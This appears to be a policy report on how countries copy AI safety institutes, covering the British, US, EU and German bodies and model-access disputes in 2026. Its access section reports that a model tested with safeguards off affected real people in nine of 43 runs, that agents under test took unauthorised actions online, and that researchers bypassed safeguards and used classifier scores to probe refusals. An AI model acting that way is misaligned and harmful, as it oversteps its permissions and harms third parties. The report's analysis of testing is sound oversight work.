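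Indonesia's commission did even better at first. It won every case it brought against leading officials in its early years, and it ranked first for capacity in an index of agencies in 53 states (Gemperle 2018, *Comparing anti-corruption agencies*). Its success made it enemies, and in 2019 the legislature passed a law that weakened it. In 2021 it lost several investigators and commissioners who had failed an exam that looked much like a loyalty test.

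Legal independence protects an agency only if politicians are willing to respect it. *Breaking Through Political Barriers* (Tomic, 2025) finds that governments often get around formal independence by influencing appointments informally or intimidating officials. Tomic recommends training the heads of agencies to win public support, so that attacking them becomes politically damaging. Hong Kong's commission had this protection. In its annual surveys from 2003 to 2006, about 99% of respondents said it deserved support.

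The United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator is an unusual success in that both the institution and the technology came from abroad. The country founded it in 2009, before it had any reactors, and hired William Travers, a former head of staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to run it. South Korea supplied the reactors. The regulator drew on the Korean authority's assessment of a similar plant and focused its own review on differences in the Gulf, such as warmer seawater. Experienced foreign staff made up for the country's inexperience with the technology. The regulator was also prepared to let an expensive project wait. The first reactor was originally planned to start in 2017, but the regulator did not license it until February 2020.

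### Governments that considered copying and didn't

Henderson's recent paper, *Theorizing Negative Cases of Policy Transfer and Diffusion through Policy Learning*, examines cases in which officials seriously considered a foreign policy but did not adopt it. Two of them, taken from earlier studies by Safuta and Lovell, are useful to anyone planning to borrow an institution.

Poland tried twice, in 2007 and 2015, to reform care for elderly and disabled people along German lines. Its expert groups were well informed, having worked with German ministries, insurers and academics, and with the World Bank. But the parties' earlier agreement on the need to imitate the West was breaking down as some politicians called for a distinctly Polish approach. The two main parties would not cooperate, money was tight, and under Polish rules all unfinished bills lapse at the end of each parliament. A plan to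 copy a foreign system needs support from more than one party if it will take longer than one parliament.

The Australian state of Victoria made smart electricity meters compulsory. Between 2009 and 2013 the programme installed 2.8 million of them, in 93% of homes and small businesses. Other states had considered doing the same, but Victorians complained about cost overruns, higher bills, privacy and health, and the programme became known as a failure. Queensland, New South Wales and Tasmania cited these problems when they chose not to make the meters compulsory.

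The other states did well not to adopt this policy, although Lovell's study treats it as one that failed to spread. They let a neighbour go first and paid attention to the complaints as well as to the 93%. An AI safety institute can just as easily report how many models it has tested, so a country copying it should ask what changed because of the tests.

### The conditions that recur

Most of the evidence comes from correlations and case studies, so it can show which conditions tend to accompany success but not which of them cause it. Five come up repeatedly:

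- People in the borrowing country understand what each part of the original is for, and have adapted it where necessary. The legal transplants are the main evidence.
- The body has the power that its central task requires. Jenkins and colleagues report a study of 42 agencies in the Asia-Pacific region in which those with robust powers to investigate and enforce tended to be much more effective than those without.
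- Its resources match its workload. In American court data from 1977 to 2003, better-funded prosecutors won more corruption convictions, which also seemed to deter others.
- Other institutions act on its findings. Mungiu-Pippidi and colleagues go so far as to say that without independent courts "there is no point in having an anti-corruption agency".
- It is independent in practice, and accountable to someone. Across 78 countries, prosecutors' actual independence from the government went strongly with lower perceived corruption. The Thai commissioners' pay rise shows why independence needs a check.

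A government should also check whether it needs a new body. The World Bank's *Anticorruption agencies* recommends reviewing existing arrangements first and notes that Britain leaves corruption largely to ordinary law enforcement. A country with a capable cybersecurity agency might reasonably start by having that agency test AI.

### How far frontier AI fits the pattern

The condition about powers is harder to meet in AI than in anti-corruption work. An anti-corruption agency investigates people whom its own country can arrest, while an AI safety institute mostly studies models that a few companies have built, usually abroad. South Korea's parliament could have given its agency the missing power by adding a single clause to the law. A small country with the political will to pass such a law still cannot guarantee that a developer in San Francisco will hand over an unreleased model, since the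 developer may prefer to do without that country's customers. The Emirati regulator also had more leverage than an AI safety institute, because the reactors stood on Emirati soil and could not run without its licence, whereas a model can reach users anywhere through the internet.

On the other hand, having so few developers makes the work lighter. An anti-corruption agency's caseload tends to grow with the population, but a country of five million people faces the same frontier models as a country of 300 million. Spending per resident is therefore a poor measure for an AI safety institute, and founders shouldn't treat Hong Kong's $12 as a target.

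The politics differ too. Anti-corruption agencies threaten the people who set their budgets, which is how Indonesia's agency got into trouble. An institute that tests foreign models may have fewer enemies at home, but it loses this protection if the government is seeking investment from the same companies or has a national champion of its own.

The biggest difference with AI is speed. Japan spent more than twenty years developing its legal codes. Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest cyber range, lasted less than eight months before AI models broke through it. A government that spent two years carefully adapting foreign tests might end up with tests that every new model passes. For AI, familiarity with the original has to include knowing how to replace its tests.

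Waiting also does more harm in AI. The Australian states lost little by watching Victoria for four years, but a country that waited that long to found an AI safety institute would have none while several generations of models came out. Tests go out of date faster than questions of organisation. The questions of who may see a developer's secrets, who controls the budget and who must act on a warning have changed little since 2023, and the older cases are the best guide to them.

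AI safety institutes can also detect mimicry by testing the same model independently and comparing results. Anti-corruption agencies never had this option, because two countries' agencies can hardly investigate the same bribe under the same conditions. The joint testing has to be demanding, because running another country's software on a public model takes little skill. In a better version, each institute would design a new test for a danger that the shared software doesn't cover, and the others would try to find flaws in it.

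## Working out which parts of the original to copy

An AI safety institute's mandate and published tests are public, but it is harder to find out who persuaded the first researchers to join or why a developer agreed to give the institute access to a model before release. A country that studies only the documents can easily leave out whatever made the original work. The British, American and European bodies also relied on different things, so a country that combines parts of all three has to know which parts depend on each other.

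### The British institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a ministry, DSIT, but it says its structure lets it "operate like a startup". It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has priority access to leading models.

Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper on the planned German institute, offers an explanation of how a government office got all this within three years. The then prime minister personally helped to recruit the first leading researchers. Their reputation attracted others, and the team published at the main AI conferences and in *Science*. Developers voluntarily gave the institute access to unreleased models because they benefited from its expertise. The institute could then tell ministers things about frontier AI that nobody else in government knew, and other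 departments began to ask it for help.

CFG's analysts found that within 81 days of its founding, the British body had hired people with more than 50 years of combined technical experience at frontier labs. It had also put Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, on its advisory board. Some labs told the analysts that they had chosen to work with the British because the British did the best work, not because they were first.

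This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. CFG calls the labs' statements anecdotal. Bitkom's members include nearly all the big global technology companies, which have an interest in dealing with a research institute instead of a regulator. Developers may also have cooperated for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the research. Helping a voluntary institute may have looked better to them than waiting for legislation. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, and a country that can hire good researchers still can't arrange to have a frontier developer in its capital.

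Bitkom's explanation is also partly circular. Good research earned the institute access to unreleased models, but some of the most useful research requires that access. Britain got started with help from the prime minister and from staff who had former colleagues at the labs. A country without such contacts could start with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A new institute could build a reputation by testing models like these without asking permission, although it would be studying dangers that are already public.

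Wählisch points out that an institute that depends on trust may lose a developer's cooperation if it criticises the developer too forcefully, while the developer can mention government testing in its own reports without revealing what the testers found. A country that succeeds in copying the British relationship with developers will have the same problems.

### The American institute as first built

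NIST, the parent agency of the US institute, published a framework for managing AI risks before the institute existed. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) notes that this framework influenced Japan's AI guidelines. Japan could therefore use American standards without copying the American institute. Foreign officials probably took the framework seriously because NIST already had a good reputation, which a new agency with the same mandate would lack.

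The US institute also had an advantage that appears in no mandate, because most of the leading developers are American. Iyer, summarising the IAPS report on the first institutes, writes that a place in government gives an institute leverage over companies unwilling to cooperate. The amount of leverage depends on the government. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States involved, according to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, a page from CERTAIN, a research centre for trustworthy AI. Germany has the largest economy in Europe, but its government had no access to the model at first, DPA reported in *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

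The US institute hired well despite being part of NIST, a standards agency. CFG notes that 74 days into its setup, the institute had appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as head of AI safety. But being part of NIST made it dependent on yearly budget decisions in Congress. The arrangement is worth copying only in countries with a standards agency whose work companies already use. Elsewhere, the institute would take on the agency's bureaucracy and get little of the benefit.

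### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy. It draws up codes of practice, enforces the AI Act and evaluates general-purpose models for what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning harm that can spread widely across the EU market.

The AI Office can demand information, so it depends less on developers' goodwill than the British institute does. But it does depend on a law that binds developers, national authorities that help enforce that law, and a market that companies don't want to leave. A small country could copy the office's structure and even its legal powers, but a developer with few customers there might still ignore its requests.

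CFG doubts that the office was well designed for testing. More than 104 days after its launch in May 2024, it had neither a chief scientist nor a head of its AI safety unit, whereas the British and American institutes had appointed leading researchers sooner. CFG suggested that the office concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific body. But the Commission's slow hiring could have resulted from its recruitment procedures rather than from combining testing with regulation. A separate scientific body would also lack the office's power to demand information unless the law gave it the same power.

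### Five functions and what they depend on

IAPS divides the work of the first institutes into research, standards and cooperation, with safety evaluations at the centre. When deciding what to copy, it helps to separate evaluations from other research and to add advice to government as another category, because evaluations protect people only if someone uses the results.

| Function | What outsiders see | What it also depends on |
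|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Published results, open-source software | Access to models before release; staff who can design new tests when the old ones become too easy |
| Research | Papers, conference talks | Researchers with a reputation of their own, and freedom to publish |
| Standards | Guidelines, codes of practice | Companies that choose to use them, or a regulator that enforces them |
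| Advice to government | Reports, briefings | Officials who ask questions and have the authority to act on the answers |
| International work | Membership of the network, joint statements | Findings or expertise that other institutes want |

A founder can start from a decision and work backwards. Suppose a health ministry has to decide whether to take some hospital systems offline when a new model comes out. It needs a warning before the release, so somebody has to test the model beforehand. If a foreign institute will share its results, the ministry needs an agreement to receive them and officials who can interpret them, but not a cyber range. If nobody will share, the country has to do the testing itself, which requires access to the model and skilled staff. A founder who started from the British organisation chart might build all five functions before finding out which the ministry needed.

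### What eight borrowers took over

The table covers eight other countries and, for seven of them, shows what CFG or Iyer recorded in 2024. Neither mentions Kenya, so its row gives only its membership of the international network. The last two columns show whether two lists from 2026 count each country as having an institute. A dash means that neither CFG nor Iyer described any functions in 2024, which isn't evidence that the country has none now.

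| Country | Position in 2024 | Functions described in 2024 | On Bitkom's list, June 2026 | On Wählisch's list, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | New institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Designing evaluations, research into standards, international work | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Plans without much detail | – | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Existing Digital Trust Centre, dating from 2022 | Testing, research on safe design, showing how and where AI produced content | Yes | Yes |
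| Canada | Plans without much detail, but five years of funding | – | Yes | Yes |
| France | Evaluation centre run by a computer science institute and a measurement laboratory | New evaluations, testing infrastructure, regular evaluation campaigns | Yes | Yes |
| India | Public consultation on an institute | – | No | Yes |
| Australia | Plans without much detail | – | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Member of the international network | – | No | Yes |

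The lists are weak evidence about the current state of these bodies, because they show only that someone counts them as institutes. They also differ, since Bitkom includes China and leaves out India and Kenya, while Wählisch does the reverse.

Kenya is the most doubtful case. It joined the international network in 2024, but a government can send a ministry official to a network meeting without having an institute. Wählisch's list gives only country names, with no details of a Kenyan body. It is safer to call Kenya a network member whose institute is unconfirmed. To confirm that one exists, one would look for the decision that created it, the ministry responsible for it and at least one piece of work it has done.

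CFG observed that institutes built from scratch, like the British one, seemed to start work faster than those that grew out of existing bodies. Yet Singapore, which gave new duties to an existing centre, had already red-teamed a frontier model by the time of the survey. Renaming an existing office is therefore not proof of mimicry. The test is whether the office takes on new work or was already doing the work under another name.

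France copied a different part of the British model. Its evaluation centre brought together Inria, the computer science institute, and LNE, the measurement laboratory, which gave it researchers and experience in testing products. These are sensible foundations for designing evaluations, but they do less to ensure that a minister hears about a dangerous result in time. CFG's survey did not treat advice to government as a separate role for any country. Anyone updating the table should ask about that role, since outsiders can't easily see it.

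### Germany's virtual institute

Germany is the best case for studying how a country chooses what to copy, because it is still choosing. The immediate reason for its new body was Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had warned could find software vulnerabilities in operating systems. Anthropic had delayed the model's release. According to DPA, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger said on 9 June, the day after the National Security Council's decision, that the body would follow the British model. It was to test new models quickly and advise the government, which are two of the five functions. The government also wanted closer work with foreign institutes and common international standards.

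"Virtual" means that the institute has begun as a joint project of two agencies, without a permanent organisation of its own. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles security, here meaning protection against cyberattacks. The Federal Network Agency, whose work includes regulating energy and telecommunications, handles safety, meaning the risk that a model itself becomes dangerous, for instance because people lose control of it. Wildberger's Digital Ministry and the Interior Ministry share responsibility, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). Bitkom had asked for one ministry to take a clear lead so that the institute could decide quickly.

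The virtual start had practical advantages. Pralle and colleagues report that the two agencies' joint core was operating by early August, about two months after the decision, and was already in contact with the British and French institutes and the AI Office. Recruiting a new team would probably have taken longer. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), the institute began work without a photo call or ceremony, so the launch does not look like a bid for publicity.

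The choice of agencies creates a more serious problem. On 29 July a German law made the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the market surveillance authority for the AI Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). About a month later, the agency became half of an institute that the government describes as explicitly not a regulator.

Pralle and colleagues explain how this could put developers off. Suppose a company voluntarily shows the institute an unreleased model. The Federal Network Agency might learn something from the tests and use it to ask the European Commission to take enforcement action against the company. Even if this never happened, a cautious company lawyer could advise against sharing the model. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might give its host agencies only general findings about frontier AI, and nothing about particular developers that the agencies could use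 for regulation.

Such a barrier would reassure developers, but it could stop a warning from reaching the people who need it. If the institute found that one model could break into hospital networks, it would not help the BSI much to hear only that frontier models are getting better at hacking. Germany would need an exception for serious dangers, with a clear rule about who receives the warning and what they may do with it. Developers would need to know the rule before they lent a model.

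### A security laboratory or a wider public institute?

Bitkom wants the German institute to work only on frontier models, and mainly on the dangers they pose to national security and sovereignty. These include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Bitkom would leave employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to other bodies. It also wants to keep the institute out of industrial policy, such as plans for data centres, partly to protect it from political capture.

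According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a wider remit that also covers privacy, ethical questions, human control over AI systems, and the AI that employers, hospitals, public offices and the police use. DFKI researchers have also drawn up a detailed concept for a German institute with colleagues from the CISPA cybersecurity centre, Oxford and Freiburg. One of them, Kevin Baum, warned on CERTAIN's page against simply building "another centre" and adding to fragmentation.

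Both sides have something to gain, though their arguments still deserve an answer. Bitkom's members would work with a partner that has no power over them. DFKI and CISPA both have sites in Saarbrücken, a candidate to host the institute, and a wider remit would probably cover more of their research.

The best argument for a wider remit is that badly designed AI already harms people in ordinary settings, such as when an automated system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, even if no frontier model is involved. According to IAPS, critics have complained that the first institutes' specialisation neglects issues such as fairness and bias. The best argument for a narrow remit is that studying these issues and testing frontier models are different kinds of work. Researchers need data from employers and knowledge of labour law to study hiring software, but they need the model, a secure network and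 experts in cyberattacks to test a frontier model's hacking skills. One small team is unlikely to do both well, and developers may hesitate to share a model with an institute that could later move into regulation.

The two sides disagree more about which subjects the institute should study than about its functions. Bitkom wants regular reports for ministries, and DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* quotes its head, Antonio Krüger, calling for an institute that "continuously advises the federal government". Germany could start with a frontier team and give the study of AI in offices and hospitals to a separate team with its own budget, or to an existing body. That would meet the need without making the frontier team responsible for everything. A country that widens the remit should at least recognise that it is changing the British original, although the British institute's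 success doesn't prove that narrow institutes work better, since nobody has compared enough of them.

The government has begun narrowly and promised to expand. The National Security Council seems to have had mainly cyber risks in mind, according to Pralle and colleagues, but the Digital Ministry plans to broaden the institute's remit in a second phase. The institute is also supposed to assess the opportunities of advanced AI, strengthen German resilience and pass security findings to business and civil society. Each task is reasonable, but together they could overload a new organisation, a danger that Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews called premature load bearing.

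Even a narrow mandate has to specify which models it covers. Pralle and colleagues argue for including specialised systems that could do comparable harm, such as genome language models that might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A mandate limited to the general-purpose models in the AI Act would exclude them. If "frontier" covers every specialised model, however, the institute will have too much to test.

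The best location for the institute depends partly on its main function. Berlin suits advice because staff can meet ministers at short notice and discuss classified material in person, and the British institute is in London for much the same reason. Saarbrücken has many research institutes close together and could suit a body devoted mainly to research. The government chose Berlin for the first phase and seems to have left the location of the second open. If it moves the institute to satisfy a region before deciding what the institute is for, it may unintentionally weaken the advisory function.

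### What is left for Germany when the EU already has an AI Office?

The AI Office already supervises the developers of general-purpose models across the EU, so a second supervisor in Berlin would duplicate its work. But national security remains the responsibility of each member state. Pralle and colleagues point out that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, not by any single country's exposure. A German institute could assess how a new model might affect German power stations, banks or ministries, even if the AI Office had found that the developer met its legal duties.

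The German institute has a useful job, but a different one from the British original's. The Commission and the Federal Network Agency already have legal powers, so the institute doesn't need to write another code of practice for developers. It needs to combine what others know about the models with what German agencies know about weaknesses at home, and its two host agencies are well placed to supply that domestic knowledge.

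### Diagnosing the German copy

The German transfer appears to have been at least partly informed. German officials were talking to the British institute before the launch, and Bitkom had pointed out some of the less visible reasons for the institute's success, such as the prime minister's role in recruiting. But much of the advice was more favourable than critical. Bitkom mentioned no failures in its description of the British institute. Wählisch discussed the institute's weaknesses at length, including a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under test took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but that article appeared three days after the German launch. It is also harder to establish what ministers had read than what lobbyists and researchers knew.

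The German institute has so far taken its purpose and some of its foreign contacts from the British one, but it does not yet have an organisation that could earn developers' trust in its own right. Bitkom argued that the first step should be to find a technical head with an international reputation, who would then attract the founding team. Germany began with agencies instead. That is a reasonable temporary arrangement, but at the end of October the government still had no concrete plans for replacing it.

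Money and staff could fix that, but not the mismatch of setting, which could also make the transfer inappropriate. When the British institute told developers that it was not a regulator, this was easy to believe because Britain had no law on frontier models for it to enforce. The German institute has copied that promise, even though one of the two agencies that form its core enforces the AI Act.

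A dated prediction would help separate these explanations. The government could write down now that it expects at least one developer to lend the institute an unreleased model by 31 August 2027, a year after the launch. If developers refuse and cite the Federal Network Agency's role, Germany should move the testers out of the agency. If they refuse because the team is too small or inexperienced, it should first hire better people. If they lend models but no ministry uses the results, the problem lies in the advisory function, and neither remedy will help much.

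### Signs that a country has copied only the name

An outsider can look for several warning signs:

- Nobody works mainly for the institute. Its staff have kept their old duties and gained an extra title.
- All its tests come from other institutes, and it has never found a flaw in one or designed a replacement.
- Its reports repeat what developers have already published about their models.
- No ministry can name a question that it put to the institute and what it did with the answer.
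- The mandate keeps growing while the number of staff stays the same.
- Its officials attend network meetings, but other institutes have never used its work.

No single sign is conclusive. A three-month-old institute will show most of them, and one that works on classified questions may have little to publish. An investigator can allow for secrecy by asking the ministries and partner institutes that should have received the results whether they did. The investigator can also compare the institute's work with what the country was doing before it existed. The BSI, for example, took part in an international meeting on AI safety standards in Seoul in December 2025, six months before the decision to found an institute. If German officials in 2027 know no more about unreleased models than the BSI did in 2025, the new institute will have added little.

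## Getting access to models built in another country

How much a government can learn about an unreleased model depends on what the developer lets the government's testers see. Anybody can test a model that is on public sale, but testers who want more access need the developer's cooperation. In 2026, testers outside the United States found that they might also need the American government's permission.

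### Levels of access

When an institute announces that it has "access" to a model, it could mean any of four kinds of access, or several at once.

| What testers get | What they can find out | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What an ordinary user can do with the product, and how easily someone can get round its safeguards | What the model can do without safeguards; anything before the public has it too |
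| An early version, for pre-deployment evaluation (testing before release) | Whether there is a danger while the developer can still fix it and others can still prepare | What the developer changes after the test |
| A version with reduced safeguards | What the model can do for someone who defeats the safeguards or steals the model | How well the safeguards protect the public |
| Internal documents and data | Why a safeguard fails, and whether the developer's own tests were sound | Anything the developer leaves out |

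On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A tester with only Fable 5 could check whether the safeguards held, but would learn much less about what an attacker could do if they failed.

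Reducing a model's safeguards can also lead the model itself to behave badly. The British institute tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Internal data can make the same testers more effective. Anthropic protects its models partly with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave American and British government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores. With the scores, a tester whose request is refused can tell whether it came closer to getting through than the previous attempt, and doesn't have to guess what to try next from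 the refusal alone. The company also found that repeated testing, with daily contact at critical times, turned up more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation could. Anthropic was describing its own partnership, so its account is probably somewhat favorable. Still, a founder negotiating with a developer should ask for time and information as well as the model.

### The June export controls

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order was an export control, a legal limit on what a company may supply to foreigners, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models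 for everyone.

The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details in writing. Anthropic later said officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government may have had another reason. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

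Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the matter, objected that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If this was right, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the order also covered Mythos 5, whose abilities went much further.

America's allies lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Nam reports that the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics received access that month and lost it too. The British government spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain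 lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to some American organisations. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company agreed in exchange to find and fix security problems itself, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic also promised American agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to help test them. The dispute therefore left American testers with more than they had before, while foreign institutes received no comparable promise.

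### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. The UK AI Security Institute had not tested it. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no reason, saying only that it was working with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing an Anthropic model in September after months of talks, but only the older Mythos 5.

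On 22 September, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

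American officials said they wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. One senior official also said the policy was "because they're American companies", and that it had applied to every new frontier model.

The security argument is partly convincing, because if a model can find holes in government networks, the US government will want to close them before more people have the model. But unless officials feared a leak, that doesn't explain why trusted British testers couldn't work at the same time. The claim about a standing policy is also hard to reconcile with Fable 5, since Anthropic had worked with both the American and British governments to test its safeguards in the weeks before launch.

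The request may not be why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) presents the request as the cause, but Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it so far.

The British government was conciliatory in public, with the Cabinet Office saying that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and pointing to the test of GPT-6 Astra, while Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, privately lobbied Washington. On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. Butcher, citing that report, links the change to Narayan's lobbying. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Better evidence that access had returned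 came on 1 December, when the institute published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted almost six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on three different days in September alone, so an institute can miss a model entirely during even a short interruption.

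### What a copy is missing

The best evidence so far of what the British institute depends on also came in September. The institute still had its staff, budget and software on 1 September, but it could not test Mythos 5.1 before release because it lacked access. This evidence avoids circular reasoning because the original institute itself temporarily lost that access. A country that copies everything except the access has therefore copied the institute incompletely.

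When Britain founded its institute, its officials knew they relied on developers' goodwill for access to models. In 2026 they also needed the consent of the developers' government. A country that copies the institute's founding documents and testing software does not get that goodwill or consent with them.

A country without frontier developers starts in a weaker position than Britain did. Bloomberg, as cited by Stan, describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Britain also had nearly three years of joint work with the companies and a minister whom officials in Washington would listen to. A new institute may have none of these advantages, and may learn of a new model only when the public does.

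Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, went further, writing that any British AI strategy that relies on Britain's AI safety institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". This seems too strong, since access came back and the safety institute can do useful work without it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, which gives the US government a reason to keep it involved. But that capacity took years of hiring to build, so a newly copied institute wouldn't have the same bargaining power.

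The remedies below differ in how well they would have worked in 2026. An agreement between governments most directly addresses the cause of the September interruption, but it could take years to negotiate. During the negotiations, a new institute can test open-weight models from its first day and sign whatever agreements it can with developers.

### Voluntary agreements with developers

Poland has taken this route. On 23 October OpenAI announced an agreement with NASK, a Polish national research institute. OpenAI describes NASK's AI Safety Research Center as Poland's AI safety institute. OpenAI and NASK plan to study how to assess more advanced systems, find security weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *Poland’s NASK and OpenAI Sign Pact to Explore AI Safety Research*, OpenAI announced no budget, schedule, first projects or testing methods, and named no models for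 NASK to assess.

The agreement could still become valuable. NASK already had a working relationship with OpenAI through CERT Polska, its team for responding to cyberattacks. Through an OpenAI programme for government agencies, CERT Polska used a model to find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers, two of which an attacker could combine to take full control of some devices. But being able to use a model to find flaws in other products doesn't mean NASK will be able to test OpenAI's next model before its release.

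A country can sign a voluntary agreement quickly, without a new law, and a developer may share more with a partner than with an authority that can fine it. A useful agreement would specify at least which models it covers, how long before release the testers get them, whether they can test them with the safeguards off, and which internal documents they will see. It could also require the developer to tell the institute promptly if the developer's home government asks it to hold a model back.

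Even a detailed agreement would not have helped in June, because a company has to obey an export control whatever it has promised abroad. In September the White House only made a request, so a company with a firm commitment to the British might have felt more able to refuse. It would still have had to weigh that commitment against its relations with its own government, which had taken a rival's model off the market three months earlier.

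### Testing as a condition of sale

A government can go further and ban developers from selling a model in the country until an independent body has tested it. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. The EU already has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, while Britain would need legislation.

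This would replace goodwill with a commercial incentive, and it would have had some effect in September. A company that wanted to satisfy both governments could have let the Americans test first and the British second, then sold the model in Britain a few weeks late. In June it would have achieved nothing, because American law forbade Anthropic from supplying the models to foreigners. To comply, the company switched them off even for its American customers, and it probably would not have defied the ban to keep a smaller market.

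The rule would also do little about a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling in Britain. Someone abroad who stole or misused such a model could still attack a British hospital.

The condition does the most harm to the country that imposes it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, British hospitals and financial firms that had built it into their work lost it without warning. A government that blocks an untested model would deny its own hospitals the same tools, though it could give them notice. The threat to block a model is therefore more credible from a large market, or from several countries that adopt the condition together.

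### Guarantees between governments

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. The university summarises their white paper in *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). Since the American government interrupted the access, it makes sense to seek guarantees from that government.

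The details of a treaty would matter more than the principle of shared access. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on the 29th. American testers work on it until the 26th, and the British may begin only after they finish. The British would have three days for testing, though the White House could truthfully say that it had not excluded anyone. A treaty could let both countries start on 1 March, or guarantee the British at least two weeks of access before release.

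A 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States to develop and run tests together did not prevent the September request. A binding treaty would be stronger, but Washington would probably insist on an exception for national security, the reason it cited in June. The exception would do less damage if the United States had to give reasons for each restriction, review it by a fixed date and name an official who could hear objections.

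Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, argues that South Korea should use its strength in chip manufacturing to bargain for access, because no advanced model can run without chips. Few countries have anything comparable, but other smaller countries could offer expertise that the Americans lack, such as tests in their own languages, or bargain as a group. They could also use the Surrey paper's argument about satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States might cut off GPS led Europe, Russia and China to pay for their own systems, and American officials who don't want allies to do the same with AI have a reason to make access predictable.

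### Open-weight models as a fallback

Once an open-weight model is public, an institute can download it, remove its safeguards, repeat a test as often as it likes and keep the model even if the developer withdraws it. This is deeper access than most companies would give.

Based on its tests, the British institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. With that lag, an open model released on 1 December would perform about as well as a closed model released between May and August. An institute that tested only open models would therefore know little about what the closed models released in September had added. The gap could be different for biology or persuasion.

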